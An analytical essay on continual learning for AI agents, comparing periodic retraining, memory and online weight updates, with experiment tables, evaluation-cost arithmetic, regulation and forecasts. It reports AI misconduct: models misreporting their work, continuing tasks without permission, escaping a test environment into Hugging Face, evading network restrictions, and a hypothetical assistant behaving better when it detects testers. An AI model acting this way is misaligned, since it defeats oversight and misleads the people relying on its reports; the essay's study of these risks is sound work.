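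The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. OpenAI also used some of the model's outputs as examples in later training, so a successor could learn the same habit by imitation. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins many times, and raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons suspiciously often.

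In March, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it still had the habit when it came out in April. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent to suppress the habit.

This was a fault in a reward that OpenAI had designed, so it is weak evidence about feedback from users. It is relevant to retraining because deployment records consist largely of the current model's own words and actions, and a session that only looks successful may become a training example for the next model. A slight tendency to overstate how well a task went would be much harder to find than mentions of goblins, which are easy to search for, and several versions might inherit it before anyone found it.

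### Would faster releases be enough?

The case for relying on releases is that a developer can teach a general lesson once, test the result fully and give it to everyone. Customers don't have to maintain a memory store or train an adapter. According to Patel, the labs' larger bet is that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce agents with general skills for long, open-ended work. Such agents would need to learn much less on each job.

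They would still have to learn each company's private facts, such as the retailer's table names. The retailer probably wouldn't let the developer train on these, and the developer has no reason to put them into weights that everyone shares. A better model might work them out faster, but without a memory it would have to do it again in every session.

The delay is also longer than the gap between releases. If T is that gap and L is the time from the end of data collection to release, a lesson waits on average

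L + T/2

If training and testing take 60 days, a figure chosen for illustration, and releases come every 66 days, a lesson takes 93 days on average to reach users. Doubling the number of releases reduces this only to about 77 days, because each version still needs its own training and testing. The correction for goblins missed GPT-5.5 because of the time these stages take. To get lessons to users much sooner, developers would have to shorten these stages as well as release more often.

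Faster releases therefore compete mainly with online updates to shared weights, and don't replace memory or company adapters.

### Where retraining ends and online updating begins

The two ways of changing shared weights follow the same steps and differ mainly in how often they repeat. Cursor's loop takes five hours, while eight months passed between Google's largest models. OpenAI offers developers a model called "chat-latest", a name that always points to a recent ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's changelog, the company released it on 5 May 2026 and had replaced the underlying model five times by 24 November, at a median interval of 43 days. An application that uses this name gets new weights without its developer doing anything, much as Cursor's users did.

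Definitions of continual learning divide this scale differently. AI Engineer includes training in periodic batches, while Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions. For forecasting, a more useful dividing line is the time a full evaluation takes. If updates are further apart than that, developers can fully evaluate each version before users get it, and the process is periodic retraining. If updates are closer together, some versions must go out after only partial checks, and the process is online updating.

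A full evaluation should probably include some monitored use by a small group, since OpenAI's other tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o. If that takes a week, a five-hour loop would produce more than 30 further versions before the first result arrived. With current methods, the shortest interval that still counts as periodic retraining is probably between one week and a few weeks. Faster testing would shorten it. A developer that could fully evaluate a model in a day could release one every other day and still be doing periodic retraining.

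## Which route does best when they are tested side by side?

In the most careful comparison so far, an agent learned more from keeping its past attempts in context than from training an adapter on them, and slightly more still from doing both. Other experiments gave different results, and in one of them training did better by a wide margin. All of these experiments used short streams of tasks, and none compared the other routes with periodic retraining on data from many customers.

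### The same tasks, learned in context or in weights

Mirtaheri and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, 109 tasks in four environments. The agent had to fix bugs in a Python library, organise files and split bills through simulated apps, measure temperatures in a text-based laboratory, and repair faulty queries to a financial database. The tasks in each environment share something worth learning, such as how the library's code is organised.

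For each new task, the agent makes 16 separate attempts, and the researchers score them before it can learn from any of them, so the score reflects only what it learned from earlier tasks. The agent then learns from these attempts, tries the same task again for extra practice, and moves on. The researchers ran every environment in five task orders.

They tested three ways of learning:

- **Context.** The harness copies past attempts into the context window, with the environment's responses and the final result, up to about 76,000 tokens. Four versions differ in whether they keep failed attempts, and in whether a full window drops its oldest attempts or stops taking new ones.
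- **Reinforcement learning.** A method called GRPO trains a LoRA adapter, using each attempt's reward minus the average for its group. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail, every attempt counts as 0 and the adapter learns nothing.
- **Self-distillation.** The adapter learns to match the predictions of a copy of the model that has seen a successful attempt or, if there is none, the feedback.

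Each of the four versions of context can be used alone or with either of the two kinds of training, which makes 12 combinations. Each kind of training can also be used without context, for a total of 14. The table gives success rates in percent. Its context rows use the version with the highest mean, which keeps only successful attempts and stops adding them once the window is full.

| How the agent learned | Bugs | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
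|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and self-distillation | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone raised the mean by 20.6 points, compared with 8.2 for reinforcement learning alone. Adding reinforcement learning to the best version of context raised the mean by only 2.2 more points, which could be due to chance, since the standard errors of the two means are 1.0 and 1.3. But reinforcement learning also raised the mean under the other three versions, by between 1.1 and 6.3 points, so it probably does help a little.

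The low score for self-distillation is harder to interpret because the two kinds of training had different budgets. Self-distillation got 48 attempts and three weight updates per task, while reinforcement learning got 32 attempts and eight updates.

### Why the agents skipped checks

With past attempts in context, agents spent less time looking things up. In the app environment they almost stopped consulting the documentation, because earlier attempts showed which commands worked. This saved effort with no obvious downside.

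In the database environment, however, they increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries. On the last database task of one stream, the agents with context ran no query before submitting in any of their 16 attempts, while the agent without learning ran one in all 16. Past attempts can show an agent how the tables are laid out, but not whether its current repair works. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the agents took a sensible shortcut too far and skipped steps that each new task still required.

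Reinforcement learning restored many of these checks. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. An agent with context alone requested $31.25 from each of the three roommates and finished. An agent that also had reinforcement learning worked out the correct share, $29.75, and read the requests back before submitting. Agents with context alone succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts at this task, and those that also had reinforcement learning succeeded in all 16.

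Reinforcement learning probably restored checks because it rewards success on the current task. If attempts that include a check succeed more often, training makes checking more likely, even when the examples in context leave it out. Unnecessary lookups would not be rewarded in the same way, and they stayed infrequent. Self-distillation restored checks less consistently, perhaps because the copy of the model that acts as teacher has already seen a solution or feedback, so its predictions favour going straight to the answer. These explanations fit the records, but the researchers did not test them by forcing or preventing checks.

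They did test what the context and the adapter each contributed, by removing one of them from agents that had learned with both. One such agent solved 43.8% of the bugs it had already seen when it had both, 32.1% with only its adapter and 23.6% with only its stored attempts. In the app environment, the stored attempts alone preserved most of the performance.

### Measuring what a learner keeps

To measure forgetting, researchers test an agent on every task after every stage of learning and put the scores in a forgetting matrix. In this invented example, the retailer's agent learns imports, then refunds, then stock counts:

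| | Imports | Refunds | Stock counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| After imports | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| After refunds | 85 | 75 | 30 |
| After stock counts | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Let R(i, k) be the score on task k after stage i, with stage 0 before any learning, and let K be the number of tasks. Backward transfer measures how later learning changed earlier skills:

BWT = (1/(K−1)) × Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)], for k from 1 to K−1

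In the example, the score on imports fell from 80 to 60 and the score on refunds fell from 75 to 70, so backward transfer is (−20 − 5)/2 = −12.5, where a negative value means forgetting.

Forward transfer measures how much earlier learning helped with tasks the agent had not yet trained on:

FWT = (1/(K−1)) × Σ [R(k−1, k) − R(0, k)], for k from 2 to K

Before the agent trained on each task, its score had risen from 30 to 40 on refunds and from 20 to 30 on stock counts, so forward transfer is +10.

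Forgetting figures from different papers may not be comparable. AI Engineer explains that some researchers measure the drop from the best earlier score instead of the score just after training. By that measure, the drop on imports is 25 points rather than 20. The CLaaS experiments also measure forgetting from the best earlier score.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to compare eight methods on Qwen3-8B. Two change only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the system prompt and keeps the best-scoring versions, and ACE maintains a playbook. Four train all the weights, two by imitating correct answers and two by reinforcement learning. The other two are Cartridges and a method that makes temporary weight changes for each input. In most tests, the model learned from prepared batches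 of about 500 examples, which is closer to periodic retraining than to learning after every job.

The model learned three new subjects in turn, first tool use, then finance questions, then biology questions. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain after it rewrote the prompt for biology. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects. It is a form of self-distillation that keeps the model close to its previous version.

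The model learned facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and the researchers tested it on both these and unchanged facts, with scores from 0 to 1. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.18 on the first batch and 0.24 on the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from 0.30 to 0.15.

Many of those "changes" were only formatting edits, though. When the researchers removed them and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer damaged the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the new ones either. GRPO scored about 0.22 on the final batch of changed facts, versus 0.17 for the untrained model, without damaging the others. Much of the apparent forgetting therefore came from messy data or strict scoring. Deployment records are messy too, so the first result may still apply there.

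In the slow-drift test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. Accuracy on future years climbed from around 50% to 62% with SDFT but fell with GEPA, ACE and GRPO. Each year had only 50 test reports, so one year's accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points, and small differences mean little.

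Agents carried out chains of steps in a copy of Gmail, where later steps depended on earlier ones, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. On three-step chains, a playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%, and training raised Qwen3-8B's from zero to 40.0%. This doesn't show which route is better, because the smaller model was trained on a larger model's successful attempts, not its own. On ten-step chains, the trained model succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

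Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompt methods fit new material quickly but degrade later, while some weight methods accumulate knowledge. The tests on new subjects and slow drift support this most directly. But GEPA forgot finance because it kept rewriting a single prompt for everything. A developer could have saved the finance version in a file and loaded it for finance questions. The result is therefore evidence against overwriting one shared text, but much weaker evidence against storing separate lessons and retrieving the relevant ones.

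### Raw history against memory systems

Raw history also did well with much stronger models. Continual Learning Bench covers six kinds of work, including database questions, sales forecasting and poker. To compare them, Asawa and colleagues express the gain from experience as a share of the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (stateful score − stateless score) / (maximum score − stateless score)

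An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it picked up 15 of the 60 points it was missing. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, had a gain of 25.4%.

With GPT-5.4, the results were:

| What the agent kept | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
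| An ACE playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Its own notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that raw history outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly support this for the playbook and the notepad, but Mem0 matched raw history on gain, and the difference in their overall scores was within the margins of error. The memory systems often kept false generalisations and outdated beliefs. Raw history at least preserves the evidence, so an agent that has drawn the wrong conclusion about a price format can recheck the original rows.

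The notepad's one advantage came with Sonnet 4.6, where it was the best system at carrying lessons across a change in the environment, although raw history adapted faster once the agent had some experience of the new conditions. Each stream had only tens of problems, so the benchmark barely tested the main strength of memory systems, which is handling more experience than a context window can hold. It did not include any method that updates weights.

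### Two tests with attackers

In the CLaaS experiments, where an agent had to keep following rules under attack, weight training did best by a wide margin, and putting past examples in context did slightly worse than no learning at all. But the context version was weaker than the one in the four-environment study. Fallah and colleagues limited its prompt to 20,000 tokens and included the attackers' messages and the verdicts but not the agent's own responses, so the agent had no examples of a good reply.

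The task also suited training. An attacker succeeds if the agent breaks even one rule, and each scenario combined the rules in a new way, so records of old attacks were of limited use. The agent probably carried over a general habit of putting the system's rules above the user's demands, and training is good at strengthening habits.

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared memory with fine-tuning in a filter that blocks attempts to trick a model into harmful behaviour. One version stored lessons as text, and the other trained an adapter on the same interactions. On types of attack new to both, the memory version scored 90.9 and the trained version 88.9 on a measure that combines attacks blocked and harmless requests allowed. The trained version missed 0.9% of attacks, compared with 12.7% for the memory version, but it refused 17.5% to 20.4% of harmless requests, compared with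 3.6% to 5.4% for the memory version.

This test gave the memory version an advantage, because it kept learning as the new attacks arrived and the trained filter did not. When both were frozen, the trained filter scored 88.9 and the memory version 84.8. The experiment is therefore better evidence for learning during use than for storing what is learned in text instead of weights.

### Why the results disagree

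Context works well when an earlier attempt closely resembles the next task, and the experiments differ in whether this was the case. The 21 app tasks in the four-environment study came from seven templates with three variants each, so a successful attempt at one variant could serve as a recipe for the other two, whereas CLaaS offered no such recipes. Stored attempts can also do harm outside their own environment. When Mirtaheri and colleagues moved them between environments, bug fixing improved but success with apps fell.

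The length of the task stream also matters, because the context window fills up. By the last of the 22 bug tasks, a window that dropped its oldest attempts held material from only about six of the 21 earlier tasks. Training helps more slowly, but its effects can keep accumulating. The database environment had the longest stream, at 44 tasks, and was the only one where reinforcement learning alone did as well as context alone.

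Reinforcement learning also depends on the quality of the reward. GRPO did well where a program could check the result but badly at predicting share prices, because the reward penalizes a sensible reading of a report whenever the market happens to fall.

Three of these papers test methods called SDPO, but the methods differ. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' version, the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a solution or feedback. CLaaS uses a similar method with different settings. Harrington and colleagues describe theirs as learning from pairs of better and worse responses. SDPO's results in one paper are therefore a poor guide to its results in another.

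### From short streams to months of work

An agent that handles 20 tasks a day, five days a week, would complete 2,600 in six months. In these comparisons, agents that learned as they worked met at most about 100 tasks in a stream, except in the filter experiment, where each stream had 640 requests to allow or block. In the bug environment, each earlier task took up roughly 12,000 tokens of the context window. At that rate, a million-token window would hold about 84 tasks, or four days' work. After that, the agent would have to condense its history, retrieve parts of it or train on it. Raw history had an advantage over the first few dozen tasks, but that doesn't show which of these three methods would work best later. The experiments also don't show whether small losses from weight updates would build up over hundreds of rounds.

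All the direct comparisons between text and weight training used models with 8 or 9 billion weights, so it is also uncertain whether their results hold for larger models. Larger models probably make better use of a long context, which would favour text, but a stronger model doesn't always learn more from experience. In Continual Learning Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2% from its raw history, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%.

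The four-environment study also gave its agents 16 attempts at the same task and a grader to judge each one, advantages a deployed agent would lack. GRPO needs repeated attempts to compute its group average. Context also benefited, because the harness could choose a successful attempt to keep. A deployed agent would therefore probably gain less than the study measured, especially from reinforcement learning. CLaaS is more realistic in this respect because it learns from single attempts.

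The reasons behind the results may carry over to frontier agents better than the rankings do. The Gemini agent that played Pokémon also copied actions from its long history instead of making new plans, so this weakness of context is not limited to small models. These comparisons have not tested whether reinforcement learning would correct it as well in a frontier agent.

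## Does the cost of checking every update hold back online weight learning?

The comparisons between routes measured how much agents learned, but a developer must also check that an updated model is safe to release. If every online update needed the same tests as a new version, a five-hour update cycle would be impossible, and developers might prefer periodic retraining or text memories even if online learning worked well. This is a serious obstacle for a general assistant, more because of the time the tests take than their price, and legal requirements add little to it.

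### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much testing a frontier developer now does before a release. OpenAI measured how Astra handled harmful requests in difficult conversations modelled on real use, with separate tests for users under 18 and for agents that can take actions. It also attacked Astra with fixed prompts and with other models that adapted their attacks over several turns. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of training, to test whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol.

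Outside groups also test the models, and their results don't always agree with the developer's. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes tests of how well a later model could help with biological attacks. OpenAI found little change from the previous model, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. Working out which result to believe is hard to do in five hours.

Developers seldom publish what these tests cost or how many people run them, but dates give some idea of how long they take. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and would expand its safety testing. OpenAI released the model 27 days later, but it also spent part of that time strengthening its safeguards.

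Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that after the release, OpenAI altered several benchmark figures within about a day. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. Astra was a fixed model, so the correction still applied to the version people were using. If OpenAI had released a new version every five hours, 91 newer versions would have come out by then.

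### How CodeBot's test results go out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. It passes its tests, then learns from its users for six months.

These results can go out of date even if nobody attacks the model. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and many truthfully explain that they are professionals testing their own systems. If 95 of every 100 people who object are telling the truth, training on user satisfaction favours helping all 100, including the five who are lying.

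CodeBot may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and be more careful with testers than with customers. Repeating the original test would then give the original result, even though CodeBot's behaviour in normal use had changed. Frozen models already recognise some tests, and OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

More frequent testing could make this worse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that test conversations may enter the data the model learns from, which could teach it to pass tests rather than to be safe. A developer can exclude its own test conversations from training, but it can't easily identify and exclude those of outside testers who pose as ordinary users.

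Monitoring the system in use can't fully replace the repeated tests that Pacchiardi and colleagues consider infeasible, because developers tune their monitors on the released model. After many updates, a monitor may raise alarms about requests that the model now handles well and miss new kinds of failure, so the monitors would need regular testing too.

### What it would take to check every update

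A developer that updates a model every five hours makes 1,752 updates a year. If a full evaluation takes two weeks, 67 updates reach users before it finishes, so the results apply to a model they no longer use.

Suppose the developer wants to be 95% confident that an update misbehaves seriously in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting p to 0.001 and solving

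(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05

gives n ≈ 2,995, so each update needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,700 for the same assurance. A year of updates would take more than 5 million trials, and that covers only one kind of misbehaviour, in situations like those in the test.

The price depends mainly on how long each trial is. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives a price of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, so a reply of 1,000 tokens costs about a cent. At that price, checking one update with 3,000 short replies costs $30, and a year of such checks costs about $53,000, which any frontier developer could afford. But testing an agent means letting it carry out a whole task, and GPT-6 Astra costs $23.80 per task on a benchmark of scientific work. If a safety trial cost the same, checking one update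 would cost $71,400 and a year of updates would cost $125 million. Both yearly totals cover only one kind of misbehaviour. A developer pays less than its customers do to run its own model, but it would probably want to test for dozens of problems.

Such a strict test would also reject many good updates. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts fails a tenth as often as the developer allows, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Larger samples reduce this problem but cost more. Even if the developer got the false-alarm rate down to 5%, the test would reject about 88 good updates a year. If each update had to pass 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 64% of good updates would fail at least one.

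The effect of those 88 false alarms depends on how the developer responds. If the developer discards each flagged update and carries on, the model loses about 5% of its learning. A false alarm comes on average after 100 hours of operation, so if each one halts the loop for a two-week investigation, the loop runs less than a quarter of the time.

Personal adapters multiply the number of checks. If a million users each have an adapter that updates every night, the operator has 365 million updates to check each year. Running 3,000 one-cent trials on every update would cost over $10,000 per user per year, far more than people pay for an assistant. The operator could instead thoroughly test a random sample each night. If it tested 3,000 adapters and found nothing wrong, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all the adapters were bad. But almost 1,000 people could still have a bad one,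 and the operator wouldn't know who they were.

### Why small changes get through

A model's safety can decline gradually, just as a rarely used skill can. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful test requests at release, and each update raises this by 0.01 percentage points. If it is updated every five hours, it will comply with 18.5% of them after a year.

A developer would need about 8 million test requests per version to distinguish the model after one of these updates from the version before it, by the formula used earlier for Cursor's edits. After 100 updates, the model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and about 1,200 requests per version are enough to distinguish it from the original. A developer that kept the original model's results for comparison could therefore catch the decline within three weeks with a test of that size.

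The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds on this principle. A deployed model would need a new evaluation only if it moved more than a set, measurable distance from the version that evaluators tested. In the example, a limit of one percentage point would make regular updates far more practical by reducing the number of full evaluations from 1,752 a year to about 17.

However, nobody knows how to measure distance in a way that reliably predicts danger. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite research in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour caused misconduct in unrelated areas. A developer that tracks refusals could see no change while the model becomes less honest about its work. If the developer also reuses the same questions 1,752 times, some updates will pass only because they happen to do well on those questions. The developer would have to keep writing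 new questions while keeping the results comparable over time.

### Do small updates trigger legal duties?

Existing rules use different triggers for a new assessment or report:

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report |
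| Illinois's SB 315 | Each year, starting in 2028 | Undergo an independent audit |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A change that undermines the case for the model's safety; for the most capable models, normally also every six months | Reassess the risks and update the report to the EU's AI Office |
| Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy | A marked rise in capability, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | Carry out a full capability assessment |
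| Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework | A large increase in effective computing power, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Evaluate the model again |

According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the trigger is deploying a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". New York uses almost the same words, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

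Large developers decide for themselves which modifications to a model count as substantial. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says they must publish a framework describing how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that New York copied its framework requirements from California.

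A single five-hour update would almost never be substantial, but a year of them probably would be, though only if the developer compares the current model with the last one it reported on. If it compares each updated model with the one just before it, it might never have to report again. Regulators could close this gap by asking developers to count cumulative change, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind included in their 2024 policies. Both have since revised those policies, but a trigger based on accumulated training suits online learning better than one based on separate versions.

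Even if every update counted, the two state laws would slow a developer only a little. They require a report before or at the time of deployment, covering details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The developer could generate most of each report automatically and wouldn't have to wait for approval. The EU code is stricter. If a deliberate change undermines the earlier safety case, the developer has to finish a full reassessment before the change reaches the market. But the code also provides for lighter evaluations at intervals, and a developer could argue that small updates leave the safety case intact.

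The laws may not have covered Cursor's Composer, the best-known example of online updates. New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per active weight per token. Composer 2.5 has about 30 billion active weights, so training it on even 30 trillion tokens would take only about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the threshold. Cursor's own training added to that total, but probably not enough to reach the threshold.

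### Approving the procedure in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical software. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which would make frequent retraining impractical. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" for approval.

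The plan describes each intended change, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software and test the result, and assesses the risks. It also states how well the updated software must perform. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. The agency's 2024 guidance allows for automatic updates and for updates that differ between hospitals.

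This replaces a review of every update with one review of the procedure, so it could greatly reduce the regulatory work that online learning requires. But the guidance recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Manufacturers can do this for software that looks for fractures in X-rays, because specialists can agree on the right answers and measure its accuracy on new images. A general agent learns whatever its users teach it, so nobody can list the changes in advance.

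The approach would suit narrow products better. The retailer could specify that its adapter may learn new file formats and price conventions, require it to reproduce the correct totals for a thousand past imports, and ban any change that gives it access to more systems. These checks wouldn't show whether the adapter had affected the agent's behaviour on other tasks, so the retailer would have to use the adapter only for imports.

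### The model OpenAI withheld

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a version of GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (The Siasat Daily, *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model*). The model was more persistent at completing tasks than its predecessor, but also more deceptive. It sometimes misreported what it had done, continued tasks without asking permission, and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

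OpenAI planned to train GPT-6.1 Astra further for later versions instead of launching it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement.

The case is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release even when a company is under pressure to ship. It is weaker evidence that testing itself is too great a burden. OpenAI lost those weeks because the model failed, and users would have been worse off if nobody had checked. The failure also didn't stop OpenAI from releasing the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol the next day.

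Faults such as exceeding permissions or leaving something out of a report matter more for online learning. Users like an agent that finishes the job, so live feedback would reward persistence, and users often don't notice these faults.

OpenAI sometimes releases models that have become worse in some respect. Its tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and it adjusted both models' refusals before release. Both were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, and OpenAI released them anyway. A check that blocked an update whenever any score fell would be stricter than OpenAI's current practice, and would probably stop an online learning loop much of the time.

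### Can checks keep up with five-hour updates?

Testing is getting cheaper. OpenAI already uses automated attackers to look for weaknesses, and the cost of running capable models is falling quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says GPT-6.2 Astra scores 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost. On that basis, the $71,400 check would cost less than $24,000 11 weeks later.

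Tests are harder to speed up than to make cheaper. A developer can run 3,000 trials at once, but the whole set takes as long as the slowest trial. A simulation can remove the wait for next Monday's sales file, but the agent still has to do its work, and a developer can't test two days of that work in five hours. So as agents take on longer jobs, a full evaluation may take more time even while each hour of testing gets cheaper.

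A developer could avoid the delay by giving each update a light check and running full evaluations in the background. Cursor's automated tests already fit into its five-hour cycle. A developer updating at that pace and running two-week evaluations back to back would complete 26 a year, and its latest fully tested version would be 67 to 134 updates behind the one in use. If an evaluation found a serious fault, the developer would have to go back at least 67 updates, and the faulty behaviour could have been in use for two weeks or more. That may be acceptable for a code editor, but it is much harder to accept for a general model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance.

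Competition could push developers to take the risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some work for safety, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on the day Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that developers sometimes hold back despite competition.

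Online updates have also brought only modest gains so far. Cursor's published improvements were mostly 2% or 3%, too little to justify much extra risk for a company whose next model is two months away. Companies would have more reason to take that risk if a rival's assistant visibly improved every week. At present, testing probably slows online updates to general models considerably, partly because developers have little to gain by accepting weaker checks.

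### Updates used only inside the company

A developer could start by updating an agent that only its own employees use. Engineers would give it plenty of feedback, and their code already goes through tests and reviews that could supply rewards. The developer would also avoid many of the rules for public releases, because California and New York require transparency reports when a developer deploys a model to others.

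The laws place some requirements on internal use. Under SB 53, large developers' frameworks must cover catastrophic risks from using their models internally and include assessments before extensive internal use (Mayer Brown, 2025). Developers also send the state rolling summaries of these assessments, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. But the summaries needn't describe every update, and the public might not hear about an internal loop for months.

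In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since tightened its rules, and Astra models must now pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before staff can use them widely as coding agents. Applying both steps to every update would rule out a five-hour cycle inside the company too. Jain suggested that the standard for public releases is higher, saying that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar" (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*).

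Tests before internal use can also come too late. On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was still training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it had further safeguards. In an online loop, a similar pause would stop the agent's learning, and the developer would have to decide whether employees could keep using the latest checkpoint.

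## Which route is likely to come first?

Forecasters who seem to disagree about which route will come first are often predicting different events. In one sense retrieval memory has already come first, because the main chat assistants carry notes from one conversation to the next. It is much less certain that notes will be the mechanism that lets an agent do the work of an experienced employee, and they have no bearing on when a frontier model will start changing its shared weights every few days.

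### Three milestones

A route is in wide use when at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made it a standard part of their main products, so that lessons from one session affect later sessions without effort by the user.

An agent matches an experienced worker when it does a job as well as a person who has held it for six months. An employer could test this by starting an agent and a new employee on the same day, with the same documents, colleagues and feedback. Six months later, graders who don't know which is which would compare their work on new tasks. The employer should also test a fresh copy of the agent, since a strong enough model might match the employee without having learned anything on the job. To find which route contributed most, the employer could remove the notes, the adapter or the weight updates in turn and see which removal lowers performance most. Success in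 one job would be weak evidence of general ability, so the milestone requires success in at least 10 of a set of 20 office occupations.

The last milestone is reached when one of the three companies has a general-purpose model whose shared weights change automatically in response to live use, at least once a week for three months. Cursor's Composer doesn't qualify because it was a specialised coding model. Only online weight updates can reach this milestone, so the forecast is about when it will be reached.

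### What forecasters have predicted

Most of these predictions come from *Perspectives on continual learning*, a post in the sequence by Subramani and colleagues. The date of Amodei's remark is from Transformer, and Patel's second forecast is from the essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*.

| Forecaster | Date | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does |
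| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | June 2025 | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 |
| Dario Amodei | August 2025 | No date, but "not as difficult as it seems" |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade to fix this and agents' other weaknesses |
| Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | December 2025 | A satisfying solution in 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | Labs release something they call continual learning in 2026; human level takes another 5 to 10 years |
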